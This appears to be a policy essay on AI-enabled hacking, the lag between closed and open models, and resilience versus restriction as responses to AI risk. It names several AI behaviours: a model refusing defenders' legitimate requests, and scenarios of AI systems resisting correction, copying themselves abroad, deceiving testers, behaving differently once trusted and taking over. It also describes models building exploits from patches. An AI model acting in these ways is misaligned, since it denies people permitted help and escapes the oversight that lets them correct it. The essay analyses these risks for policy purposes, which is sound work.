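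The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports Lyptus Research's finding that the length of offensive cyber tasks AI models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, and that open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months. If so, open models can handle tasks half as long as closed models can.

This arithmetic is only illustrative. It assumes smooth growth, but AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in models' hacking ability in April 2026 and warns that its lag doesn't predict when open models will repeat them. The arithmetic also mixes different measurements, since AISI's two lags come from success rates and completed steps, while the doubling time is for task length.

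Spending more on running a model can matter more than the lag between closed and open models. Lyptus found that the length of tasks one closed model could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could process five times as much text. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. If open models gain as much from a larger budget, an attacker who pays for it could more than make up for a six-month lag behind a closed model on the smaller budget.

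The percentages are also a poor guide to when a particular danger will arrive. If a model able to complete ten-hour tasks could break into a hospital's computer systems, hospitals have to be ready by the time open models can complete such tasks, however far closed models have advanced by then.

### How long defences take

Governments can notice a new capability quickly when they test models. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted route in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while an older model always failed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. It also cautioned that the network had no human defenders,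 so the result doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

The same test shows how quickly costs fall. A typical success cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If open models take six to seven months to catch up, organisations have until about mid-2027 to act on the warning, and probably not that long, because the lag starts when a model is released rather than when a test is published.

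Forecasting a model's capabilities can be hard even for its developer. Z.ai says the hacking ability of GLM-5.3 "developed faster than we expected", so outsiders can hardly rely on advance notice.

Developing software fixes has become fast outside DARPA's competition too. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

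Deploying a fix is much slower. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, largely to protect people who are slow to update. Those months take up most of the buffer, and a browser is far easier to update than a hospital's equipment. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

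AI also makes slow deployment more dangerous, because it helps attackers exploit the flaws that published fixes reveal. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. Epoch later ran a similar experiment with GLM-5.3 on fixes visible in Firefox's public code that had not yet reached users. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report, states that the model succeeded against all six Firefox releases from mid-September to late October, in 12 to 48 hours each. It failed against Chrome, although Epoch spent about $100,000 trying. Epoch warns that a better model might succeed, but the result suggests that how a company builds and delivers its software still matters.

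Institutions change more slowly than software, as the responses to smoking and airborne Covid showed. Even DARPA's competition, which only had to produce new tools, lasted two years. A new laboratory needs money, a site, construction and trained staff, and is very unlikely to be ready within six months.

A buffer of about half a year is long enough to repair well-maintained software, but too short to reform a health service. Slow defences therefore have to be under way before anyone knows exactly which capability is coming. This favours measures that work against many threats, such as air filters, spare hospital capacity and the staff to install updates quickly.

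### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it to the public. The aim was to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

Outside tests support Anthropic's view that the model was unusually capable. AISI counted it among the largest jumps it had seen, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about 15 benchmarks and concludes that the model was a major advance in building attacks. But Anthropic found that its public models could already build some attacks from patches once it switched off their safeguards, so the buffer for those weaker abilities had started earlier and was partly used up.

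jyn, in *a year to fix security*, a programmer's blog post, describes Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak, as working with companies, foundations, governments and non-profit organisations across the technology industry. jyn thinks they did a lot of good, but notes with some discomfort that both later became products for sale.

Firefox is an example of what defenders can do with early access. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an earlier Anthropic model led to fixes for 22 security bugs in one release. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla concluded that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively".

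We can't tell from the number of fixes how many flaws remain, or which ones criminals would have found. Epoch ran its experiment about five months after these repairs, and GLM-5.3 still broke into six releases in a row. Each time it rediscovered an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch reported it. Mozilla used early access to remove hundreds of old flaws, but it keeps publishing new fixes, and each one starts another short race between users installing it and attackers exploiting the flaw it fixes.

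Most people didn't need access to Mythos Preview to benefit from it. A Firefox user only had to install the update. But those who depended on software that no participant was checking, such as a hospital with a records system from a small supplier, were left out. Ordinary commercial models could also refuse to help defenders outside such programmes, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

Anthropic could have admitted more defenders, but each additional organisation would have increased the risk that someone would misuse or leak the access. A restricted programme can reduce this trade-off by giving priority to maintainers of widely used software, since one repair then protects millions of people. This approach does less for organisations whose software is unusual or whose main difficulty is installing updates.

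### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's delay was much shorter. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai offered broader access through its own service and finally released the weights. The Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026) dates the weights' release to the evening of 28 August.

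eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia AI wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the precedent matters because the buffer depends on what these developers decide.

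Z.ai also published a register of 2,436 flaws that the model had found in 269 open-source projects. The technology site news.baeke.info (2026) reports that Z.ai worked on them with Chinese security teams, and that it had disclosed 53 at launch and was keeping the other 2,383 secret. Secrecy is normal while maintainers write fixes. But the register's total doesn't show how many flaws have been fixed, and after 28 August anyone with the weights could look for the same flaws.

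Two weeks is enough to test a model and perhaps to fix the most urgent problems, but not to protect most users. In the earlier example, each day 10 per cent of the clinics still exposed install a fix. Even if every fix had been ready on 14 August, 23 per cent of the clinics would still have been exposed two weeks later.

The restrictions on who could use GLM-5.3's hacking abilities became mostly ineffective once Z.ai published the model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

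Z.ai's partners had a short head start, while other defenders got the weights on the same day as the attackers. A small security team outside both Glasswing and Z.ai's partner group got its first chance to use such a model on its own computers on 28 August, the day the buffer ended.

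## Resilience instead of restriction, and the harms that cannot be undone

When nobody can tell which danger will come next, the case for building general resilience is stronger than the case for restricting particular technologies. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued this about chemicals, nuclear power and other hazards in the 1970s and 1980s, and Narayanan and Kapoor now make a similar argument about AI. It is the best argument for the priority claim, which holds that most effort should go into society's defences. Its main weakness is that it relies on society learning from disasters, which is impossible if society doesn't survive them.

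### Anticipation and resilience

In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky describes two strategies for dealing with danger. In anticipation, a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, for example by forbidding the sale of a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear, and to learn from them. His example of resilience is an industry that can create new drugs for new diseases.

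Resilience can protect people better than specific precautions when it is hard to predict which disaster will happen. Suppose a country faces ten equally likely disasters, exactly one of which will happen and do $1 billion of damage. The country can afford either specific protection against two of them, which works 90 per cent of the time, or an emergency service that halves the damage from any of them. The specific protection prevents $180 million of damage on average, because it probably covers the wrong disasters, while the emergency service prevents $500 million. Specific protection is better only if forecasters have more than a 56 per cent chance of including the right disaster in their two choices.

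Wildavsky thinks resilience is the worse strategy only when people know what will happen, when it will happen, how to prevent it and how much prevention is needed, and then act on that knowledge. Short (1990) reduces these conditions to two in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book and several others.

| | People know what to do | People don't know what to do |
|---|---|---|
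| The danger is predictable | Anticipation | More resilience, less anticipation |
| The danger is unpredictable | More resilience, less anticipation | Resilience |

Measles belongs in the top left, since doctors know it will spread and they have an effective vaccine. A virus nobody has seen before belongs in the bottom right, where good laboratories and spare hospital beds are more useful than a list of banned activities.

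Wildavsky also thought that prevention could make people less safe. In *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter he wrote after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he attacked the rule that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against harm. The steam engine would have failed this test, and engineers make later models safer by learning from the faults of the first ones. Money spent guarding against imagined dangers is also unavailable when a real one arrives.

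Short found many of Wildavsky's examples strong, but called the assumptions behind his general preference for resilience "at least questionable, and at worst dangerous". Some of the health gains that Wildavsky credited to trial and error probably came from governments that monitored disease before it spread, which is a form of anticipation. Wildavsky also added up benefits and harms across society, with little attention to people harmed by others' errors, such as customers who lose money while their bank learns from its mistakes.

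### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this line of thought to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. By calling AI normal, they mean that it is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will spread over decades as companies, laws and habits change. They present this as the median outcome rather than a certainty.

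Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restriction begins with the difficulty of estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. If the disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the restriction prevents $10 billion of damage on average, ten times its cost. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, it prevents $100 million, a tenth of its cost. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither kind of evidence exists for AI catastrophes, so forecasters rely on personal judgement and often differ by factors of ten or more. A government that restricts people's freedom because of such a forecast also has trouble justifying itself to citizens who reasonably reject it.

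Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research could show that it was zero all along. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements ruled that out. They also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning an AI system doing enormous harm by pursuing goals that people didn't intend. They therefore want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself, through research, monitoring of how people use AI, and reports of failures.

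A speculative risk can still be urgent. The astronomers could wait because they needed only a few more observations and had seven years before the possible impact. But if researchers needed ten years to find out whether a kind of AI system was dangerous, and companies needed only five to build it, someone would have to decide what to do before knowing the answer.

For such decisions, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the reasons for them turn out to be wrong. They group resilience measures into four kinds.

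| Kind of measure | Examples | If AI becomes hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of society | A free press; fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks; transparency rules; technical experts in government | Still useful |
| Direct preparation | Early warning; incident reports; protection for whistleblowers; helping defenders adopt AI | Still useful |
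| Spreading AI and the power to regulate it | Open model releases; competition; several regulators instead of one | Could make control harder |

They hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on the first three. They recommend the fourth cautiously, provided that governments get better at changing course. Open releases fit this condition badly, because a government that changes its mind can't recall the weights, though it could reverse a decision to have several regulators.

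### Why they reject nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Toner that falling costs make permanent restrictions harder to enforce and more intrusive. They add that nonproliferation would itself make society more fragile, partly because too many products would depend on the same few models, a concern Shelby shares. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also lose the deep access that some safety research needs. And a society that had relied on keeping models secret would have little else to protect it once somebody leaked the weights.

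Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection to restriction is that it concentrates power by leaving governments and a few companies in control of AI. The users they worry about most, however, are terrorists, authoritarian governments and ordinary profit-seeking businesses. The same habit of central control can affect product design. For example, a developer that wants its chatbot to recognise criminals might let it read each user's search history. This could improve some refusals, but it would also give the chatbot access to more private information and so increase the damage it could do if it malfunctioned.

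In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI has so far had normal economic effects but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan say that an intervention is more extraordinary the more it has these features:

- It acts on harm that people predict rather than harm that has occurred.
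- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It avoids the normal democratic process, for example through an emergency order.

An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification, but it isn't necessarily ruled out. They regard testing before release as a fairly mild intervention and export controls on chips as a modest one. A licensing system for every capable model would be much more restrictive.

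The three features don't separate resilience from restriction as clearly as the essay's argument requires. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of synthetic DNA orders. A law requiring it would have two of the features, since it would act largely on predicted harm and would burden laboratories that have never helped a terrorist. It is more acceptable because it costs little, interferes with few honest customers and could pass through a legislature in the usual way. Some rules for AI developers might meet the same standard.

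History gives them some support. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have criminalised all distribution of bomb-making information on the internet. The government also restricted, and later allowed, exports of encryption software, which now protects online banking. In both cases, officials could have damaged a useful technology without doing much to stop criminals. But the harms in these cases would have left society functioning, so a government that restricted too little could still have corrected its mistake.

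Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for institutions to adopt AI, so the slow economic change they expect would not protect against misuse. They rely instead on governments and companies to strengthen defences, but say this may not happen because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They think the American federal government is bad at all of these, whereas a president can impose restrictions alone.

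Comparing resilience with restriction means considering how likely each policy is to be carried out properly. For example, a resilience programme might prevent 80 per cent of some harm if carried out properly but have only a 30 per cent chance of that, while a restriction might prevent 40 per cent and have a 70 per cent chance. On average, the programme would prevent 24 per cent of the harm and the restriction 28 per cent, so the restriction would be the better choice even though the programme could prevent more. Kapoor and Narayanan would respond by improving how government normally works, which would also help with many other problems. But if AI moves quickly, these improvements may come too late.

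### Does resilience matter more when the risk is severe?

Brian Jackson, a researcher at RAND, thinks resilience matters more as AI gets more dangerous. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) starts from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly, because nobody can foresee every combination of failures. If companies add AI agents to such systems, incidents may become a permanent consequence of using AI.

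A country's net gain from AI is then its benefits minus those costs, and a country that reaches advanced AI second may end up ahead if it suffers less damage. Jackson considers four worlds, from one with occasional small incidents to one in which the costs greatly exceed the benefits. For the middle two, he shows the effect of cutting costs by 5 per cent. The table applies the same cut to all four, using invented amounts and assuming that each country's benefits from AI are $100 billion a year.

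| World | Yearly cost to the leader | Leader's yearly result | Result for a rival with 5 per cent lower costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant net benefit | $10 billion | +$90 billion | +$90.5 billion |
| Small net benefit | $98 billion | +$2 billion | +$6.9 billion |
| Small net cost | $102 billion | −$2 billion | +$3.1 billion |
| Significant net cost | $300 billion | −$200 billion | −$185 billion |

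If the rival starts five years late, it needs 900 years to catch up in the first world but just over two years in the second. In the third, the leader has already lost $10 billion by the time the rival starts. In the fourth, resilience saves $15 billion a year, the largest amount in the table, although both countries would have been better off without AI.

The argument works over a wide range of severity, but it assumes that resilience removes the same share of the damage however bad things get, which is doubtful for the worst cases. None of Jackson's four worlds goes as far as human extinction. A fire brigade may halve the damage from one burning house but do almost nothing when the whole city, including the fire station, is on fire. The value of resilience therefore probably rises with the severity of the risk up to some point, then falls towards zero as the disaster destroys the means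 of recovery.

### A 1 per cent chance every year

Suppose that each year brings a 1 per cent chance of a disaster from which society can never recover. The chance of avoiding it is about 60 per cent over 50 years (0.99^50) and about 37 per cent over a century. Recovering from every fraud, blackout and epidemic would not improve these odds unless the measures that made recovery possible also made the unrecoverable disaster less likely. If they cut its yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of avoiding it for 50 years would rise to about 95 per cent.

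The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and experience is a poor way to find the real figure. Fifty years without a disaster would be likely whether the yearly risk was 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, so it would be weak evidence for one figure over the other. Wildavsky argued that society had got safer while introducing new hazards, and that the benefits of new things must therefore exceed their dangers. This reasoning can work for steam engines, because they exploded often enough for engineers to learn from the accidents, but it can't rule out a rare disaster that would have left nobody to record it.

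Wildavsky had allowed for this. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if a slight error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. In his letter the following year, Wildavsky wanted people to guard in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous evils, and to deal with the rest as they arose. He also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a country should not depend on a single source.

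If one of the ten disasters in the example instead does $100 billion of damage, and the emergency service is useless against it, the service still saves $450 million on average by halving the damage from the other nine. Specific protection against the worst disaster saves $9 billion on average if it works 90 per cent of the time. If that protection cost as much as the emergency service, it would be the better purchase as long as it worked more than 4.5 per cent of the time. The country can choose it without knowing which disaster will happen, but it does need to know which one it couldn't recover from and have some way of preventing it.

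Anticipating irreversible harm therefore doesn't require meeting one of Wildavsky's conditions, knowing what is coming and when, but people still need to know what to do and have a reason to take one particular disaster seriously. Wildavsky and Weiner pointed out that the number of possible nightmares is potentially limitless, and that a country that tried to prevent them all would have nothing left for ordinary emergencies. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object to calculations that treat extinction as an infinite loss, because any restriction then seems worthwhile, however unlikely the danger.

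People can act against a threat they only partly understand. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, gives the example of Venice during the Black Death, where people knew that something was spreading the disease although they had never heard of bacteria. Baum considers resilience and conventional risk analysis about equally suitable for such threats in general, but thinks the resilience approach is less suited to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Venice could lose many of its people and remain a city, but people may not be able to recover in the same way from a more capable opponent that doesn't want them to regain control.

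### The case for keeping advanced AI in few hands

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the main case for nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare advanced chips to the materials for nuclear weapons, which governments guard because a terrorist group that obtained them might not fear retaliation. They would rely more on deterrence to restrain states. A government that raced to build AI capable of dominating other countries would have to expect rivals to sabotage the project.

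Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that open models are at most months behind the frontier. Toner's distinction between fixed-capability and frontier targets implies that this reply is strong for abilities that already exist and weaker for the newest systems. If the most capable systems pose the worst danger, restrictions may be most practical in the cases where resilience is weakest.

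But restricting who can build these systems doesn't make the permitted builders careful. The Hugging Face breach began inside a leading developer, not with a terrorist who had obtained its model. If ten developers each have a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster, the total risk is about 2 per cent a year. A treaty that reduced their number to two would lower the total to 0.4 per cent, but it would return to 2 per cent if secrecy and rivalry made each remaining developer five times as likely to cause a disaster. A treaty would therefore need inspections as well as a limit on numbers.

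Concentrated power may also be irreversible. A government with sole control of advanced AI might no longer need soldiers who could refuse orders or workers who could strike, and a dictatorship without these weaknesses could last a very long time. Suppose a restriction halves the 1 per cent yearly risk of losing control but adds a 0.3 per cent yearly risk of permanent dictatorship. The chance of avoiding both for 50 years rises from about 60 to 67 per cent. If it adds 0.7 per cent instead, the chance falls to about 55 per cent. Irreversible harm is a reason for restriction only if the restriction doesn't create a comparable danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about power is strongest on this point.

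The benefit of a temporary restriction, like that of an adaptation buffer, depends mostly on how people use the time. If the yearly risk of disaster is 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding disaster for 50 years is 60.5 per cent. If developers slow down for five years and the yearly risk halves during that period before returning to 1 per cent, that chance rises only to 62 per cent. If researchers also use the five years to find methods that keep the yearly risk at 0.1 per cent afterwards, it rises to 93 per cent.

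### Whether defences could keep up

In *AI 2027* (2025), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their colleagues described a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the same group argues that AI need not spread slowly, because people can start using a chatbot without waiting for an institution to reorganise. The group also doubts that ordinary organisational controls would hold against far more capable systems, and objects to giving speculative risks a low priority.

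Much of this disagreement concerns testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give an AI system important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone asked it to fetch some quickly would never get control of a factory. Careful organisations adopt technology this way, and it would catch many faults, but it works less well if the system behaves differently once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but consider it an engineering problem and note that better AI also helps people detect it. Another difficulty is that harm can occur during a test, as it did in the Hugging Face breach, before anyone had decided to trust the model with real work.

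In a July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin argued that the scenario underrates defence, because in it the leading AI system improves enormously while everyone else's ability to protect themselves hardly changes. He thinks technology good enough to cure most diseases should also make it easier to detect and block a new one. This argument fits his programme of defensive acceleration. It also leads him to distrust plans that put a single well-behaved AI project ahead of all others, since a world where many people have strong defences is harder for anyone to take over.

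He is right that a comparison should give attackers and defenders the technology of the same year. A plague designed in 2030 would be fought with the medicine of 2030. But medicines and air filters, like software fixes, protect people only once they are in use, and an attacker can choose when to strike.

His reply also depends on the defences failing independently. If three defences each fail 20 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, all three fail together 0.8 per cent of the time. If the same AI system runs the hospital laboratories, the air monitors and the emergency messages, one fault could disable all three, and the chance of total failure could be close to 20 per cent. In 1990, Short expressed this reservation about Wildavsky's faith in backups. Defences against loss of control therefore need some parts that don't depend on the AI they are meant to contain, even if those parts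 are slower or more expensive. Buterin's air filters are one example, as long as the AI can't switch them off.

### Being able to afford a shutdown

One proposal for managing loss-of-control incidents is to preserve society's ability to respond and to withstand the disruption of shutdowns. The rationale is that people may be technically able to stop an AI system but not dare to, because too much depends on the system.

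Suppose one AI system schedules a country's freight, checks its payments and assigns its ambulances, and officials receive evidence that it has begun to resist correction. Switching it off for a week would cost $10 billion, and leaving it on could cost $200 billion if the evidence is right. A government that compares only expected costs should switch it off once the chance that the evidence is right exceeds 5 per cent. If older software and trained staff could take over most of the work, the shutdown might cost $1 billion, and the threshold would fall to 0.5 per cent, so the government could respond to a much weaker warning.

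In practice the difference would probably be larger, because the harm from a shutdown is immediate and certain, while the danger is disputed. A minister who stops the ambulances over a false alarm may lose office. Companies that sell the system will also have reasons to call the evidence weak.

Several measures would make the decision easier:

- Hospitals, banks and transport companies keep staff who can work without AI and rehearse doing so.
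- A law settles in advance who may order a shutdown and on what evidence.
- Emergency services have a way to communicate that doesn't run through the system in question.
- A public fund compensates those who lose money, so that operators have less reason to hide a problem.

Most of these resemble Shelby's advice to banks about backups, but a bank prepares for a system that stops working, while a country preparing for loss of control has to be ready to stop a system that is still working very well. Backups are hardest to justify in that situation. For example, keeping 1,000 human freight schedulers trained looks like waste when the AI has made no serious mistake in five years.

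This is a better answer to the argument from irreversible harm than a promise to recover afterwards. A resilient society is more willing to interrupt the chain of events while recovery is still possible, so preparation for small failures can reduce the chance of a large one. Such preparation helps only if officials notice that something is wrong and the shutdown works. An AI system that has copied itself to computers abroad will continue to run there, and nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model. The measures are therefore a reason to combine resilience with limits on what AI systems can reach.

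### Losing influence without a shock

People could also lose control without any incident. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes decisive existential risk, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable AI, from accumulative existential risk, in which smaller threats gradually weaken a society's political and economic structures. They blame attackers less than she does and ordinary capitalism more. They think slow harms such as rising inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press probably won't threaten humanity's existence. But if AI is a normal technology, they consider these harms far more important than the catastrophic ones.

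People could lose influence in the same way they lose control in Bernardi and colleagues' case, with institutions handing decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason. Voters might still choose a minister, but the minister couldn't explain the ministry's regulations and would have no staff who could write different ones. People have had some power over companies and governments because those institutions needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does more of the work, and companies that own AI pay more of the tax, institutions would lose less by ignoring people.

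Suppose the number of important government decisions made by people falls by 3 per cent each year. Nobody would notice much in any one year, and there would be no date on which to declare an emergency. After 25 years, people would make fewer than half as many of these decisions as at the start. Measures of resilience based on recovery time would not detect the change, because services would have run without interruption and might even have improved.

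Learning by trial and error also works badly here. Wildavsky and Weiner observed that people can only react to evils they recognise. Everyone agrees that a collapsed bridge is a failure, but when a legislature relies more and more on AI advice, some citizens see a loss of self-government and others see better laws. The people who would have to correct the mistake are also losing the ability to correct it, so waiting for clear evidence does more harm than it would with a dangerous bridge.

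Adaptation can make this harder to notice. Generous welfare payments to people who lose their jobs are worth making because they are a good remedy for lost income. But they don't replace the bargaining power those people had when they could withdraw their labour, and by making the change more comfortable, they may reduce resistance to the next step.

Some of the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend address the problem directly. Newspapers that can investigate AI systems, workers who can negotiate over their use and several regulators instead of one all keep power spread among more people. They would be useful even if the gradual loss of influence never becomes permanent. Competition between AI companies has mixed effects, because it prevents one company from controlling everything but also pushes each company to replace slow human decisions with fast automatic ones before its rivals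 do.

A government could also create the missing moment of decision, for example by requiring that every important power it gives to an AI system expire after five years unless the legislature renews it. Before each renewal, a department would have to show that its own staff could still do the work. This would turn a gradual drift into a series of choices that the public can see and reverse. The rule would fail if legislators renewed everything on the advice of the same AI system, or if the test of the staff became a formality. It would also have to start early, while the department still had people who knew how to do the job.

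## The objection that resilience excuses unsafe models

Some critics of resilience, and several of its supporters, worry that developers will treat better public defences as permission to release less safe models. A country that can manage without an AI system can switch it off, but it also has less reason to be strict about how the system behaves, and so does the company that built it.

### Moral hazard, cost shifting and political cover

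Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when others bear or reduce the resulting harm. If banks already stop most voice fraud, a company that sells voice-cloning software has less reason to check that speakers have consented. Supporters of adaptation have raised this worry themselves. In a statement on their paper's possible adverse impacts, Bernardi and colleagues say their main concern is that readers will mistake the paper for a call to put less emphasis on capability-modifying interventions.

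Cost shifting means that the public bears the burden of the defences while developers keep the profits. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defences outside models, but they end the essay with this complaint, writing that such defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, any picture or video could now be artificial, so everyone has to learn new ways to judge what is genuine, and this is one of dozens of changes people will have to make.

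Companies may also cite society's defences to resist obligations on their models. In August 2026 Simons and colleagues wrote that technology companies have adopted the word "resilience" when promoting their philanthropy and opposing regulation, and warned that it could become an empty buzzword.

These complaints need separate evidence, because a developer could cut its safety testing without mentioning resilience, and a company could lobby against new rules while still paying for air filters in schools.

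### A safeguard that seems not worth having

Suppose a model would do 100 units of harm a year, and a safeguard that costs the developer the equivalent of 10 units would prevent a quarter of whatever harm remains after other defences. With no other defences, the safeguard prevents 25 units, so it is worth having. If society then adapts and the harm falls to 30 units, the same safeguard prevents only 7.5, which is less than it costs, and dropping it seems sensible.

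This assumes that adaptation always works. If it fails completely one year in five, expected harm is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44, and the safeguard prevents 11, which makes it worth having again. It breaks even at a failure rate of one in seven, where expected harm is 40 and the safeguard prevents 10. So anyone who wants to drop the safeguard because society has adapted has to show that adaptation fails less than one year in seven. Bengio and colleagues describe current resilience efforts as largely untested, so hardly anyone could show this at present.

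The case for the safeguard gets stronger if adaptation tends to fail in the worst years. Suppose harm without adaptation would be 50 in four years out of five and 300 in the fifth, which still averages 100. If adaptation removes 70 per cent of the harm in ordinary years and none in the bad year, expected harm is 72 a year and the safeguard prevents 18 of that. This assumes the safeguard still works in the bad year, which a developer would also have to show.

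A developer could use a safety case to argue openly for dropping a safeguard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) mentions that a developer might argue that its models make society robust enough to be safe on balance even if people misuse them. The paper builds a case for safeguards instead, and finds that case hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm. A case built on resilience would have similar trouble with such threats, because society's defences also need time to respond.

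### When adaptation changes what a developer does

The comparison so far has counted costs to everyone, but a developer counts mainly its own, and moral hazard depends on how much of the harm the developer would have paid for. Suppose lawsuits and lost customers cost the developer half as much as the harm its model does. Without adaptation, the safeguard costs the developer 10 and saves it 12.5, so the developer keeps the safeguard. With adaptation that fails one year in five, the safeguard saves the developer only 5.5, so the developer drops it, although society as a whole would be better off if the developer kept it.

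If the developer instead pays for only a tenth of the harm, the safeguard would save it just 2.5 even without adaptation. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer has no financial reason to use it, and adaptation can't make the developer any more careless about it. Moral hazard is therefore a danger mainly among developers that already face serious liability or pressure from customers. Where developers pay for little of the harm they cause, the more basic problem is the missing liability.

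Even a strong moral hazard wouldn't make adaptation a mistake in this example. The safeguard alone leaves 75 units of harm, while adaptation alone leaves an expected 44. To cancel the benefit, developers would have to drop the safeguard and also release models dangerous enough to raise the underlying harm from 100 to about 170. That could happen over several years if better defences persuaded developers to release more capable models sooner.

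### What studies of drivers and voters found

Researchers have looked for moral hazard in several other fields, with mixed results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the developers of advanced AI, cites a study of traffic deaths by the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence that drivers take less care once insured. Research on seat belts is less clear. Some drivers may drive faster because they feel protected, but this effect is unpredictable across many such safety measures.

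In climate policy, the corresponding worry is that people who hear about flood defences will care less about cutting emissions. Many environmentalists once avoided discussing adaptation for this reason. In 2014 researchers tested this worry on 800 people in Britain. Each person read a short text about how either individuals or the government could act, either to cut emissions or to adapt to climate change. They then answered questions about their beliefs, their own intentions and the policies they supported.

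On average, people who had read about adaptation supported emission cuts no less than people who had read about the cuts themselves. Among people who had worried least about climate change beforehand, those who read about adaptation supported emission cuts more. Perhaps reading about flood defences made the danger seem real to them without suggesting that they had to give anything up. However, with about 400 people reading each kind of text, the experiment would probably have missed a difference as small as a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

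The feared effect also did not appear in two earlier experiments. In one, people who answered questions about adapting to a rising sea became more willing to cut their own emissions. In the other, information about adaptation did not change support for cuts. A much larger experiment, with about 340,000 Facebook users, tested messages about geoengineering, meaning technology to cool the planet or remove carbon dioxide from the air. The messages mostly did not change people's willingness to support an environmental charity.

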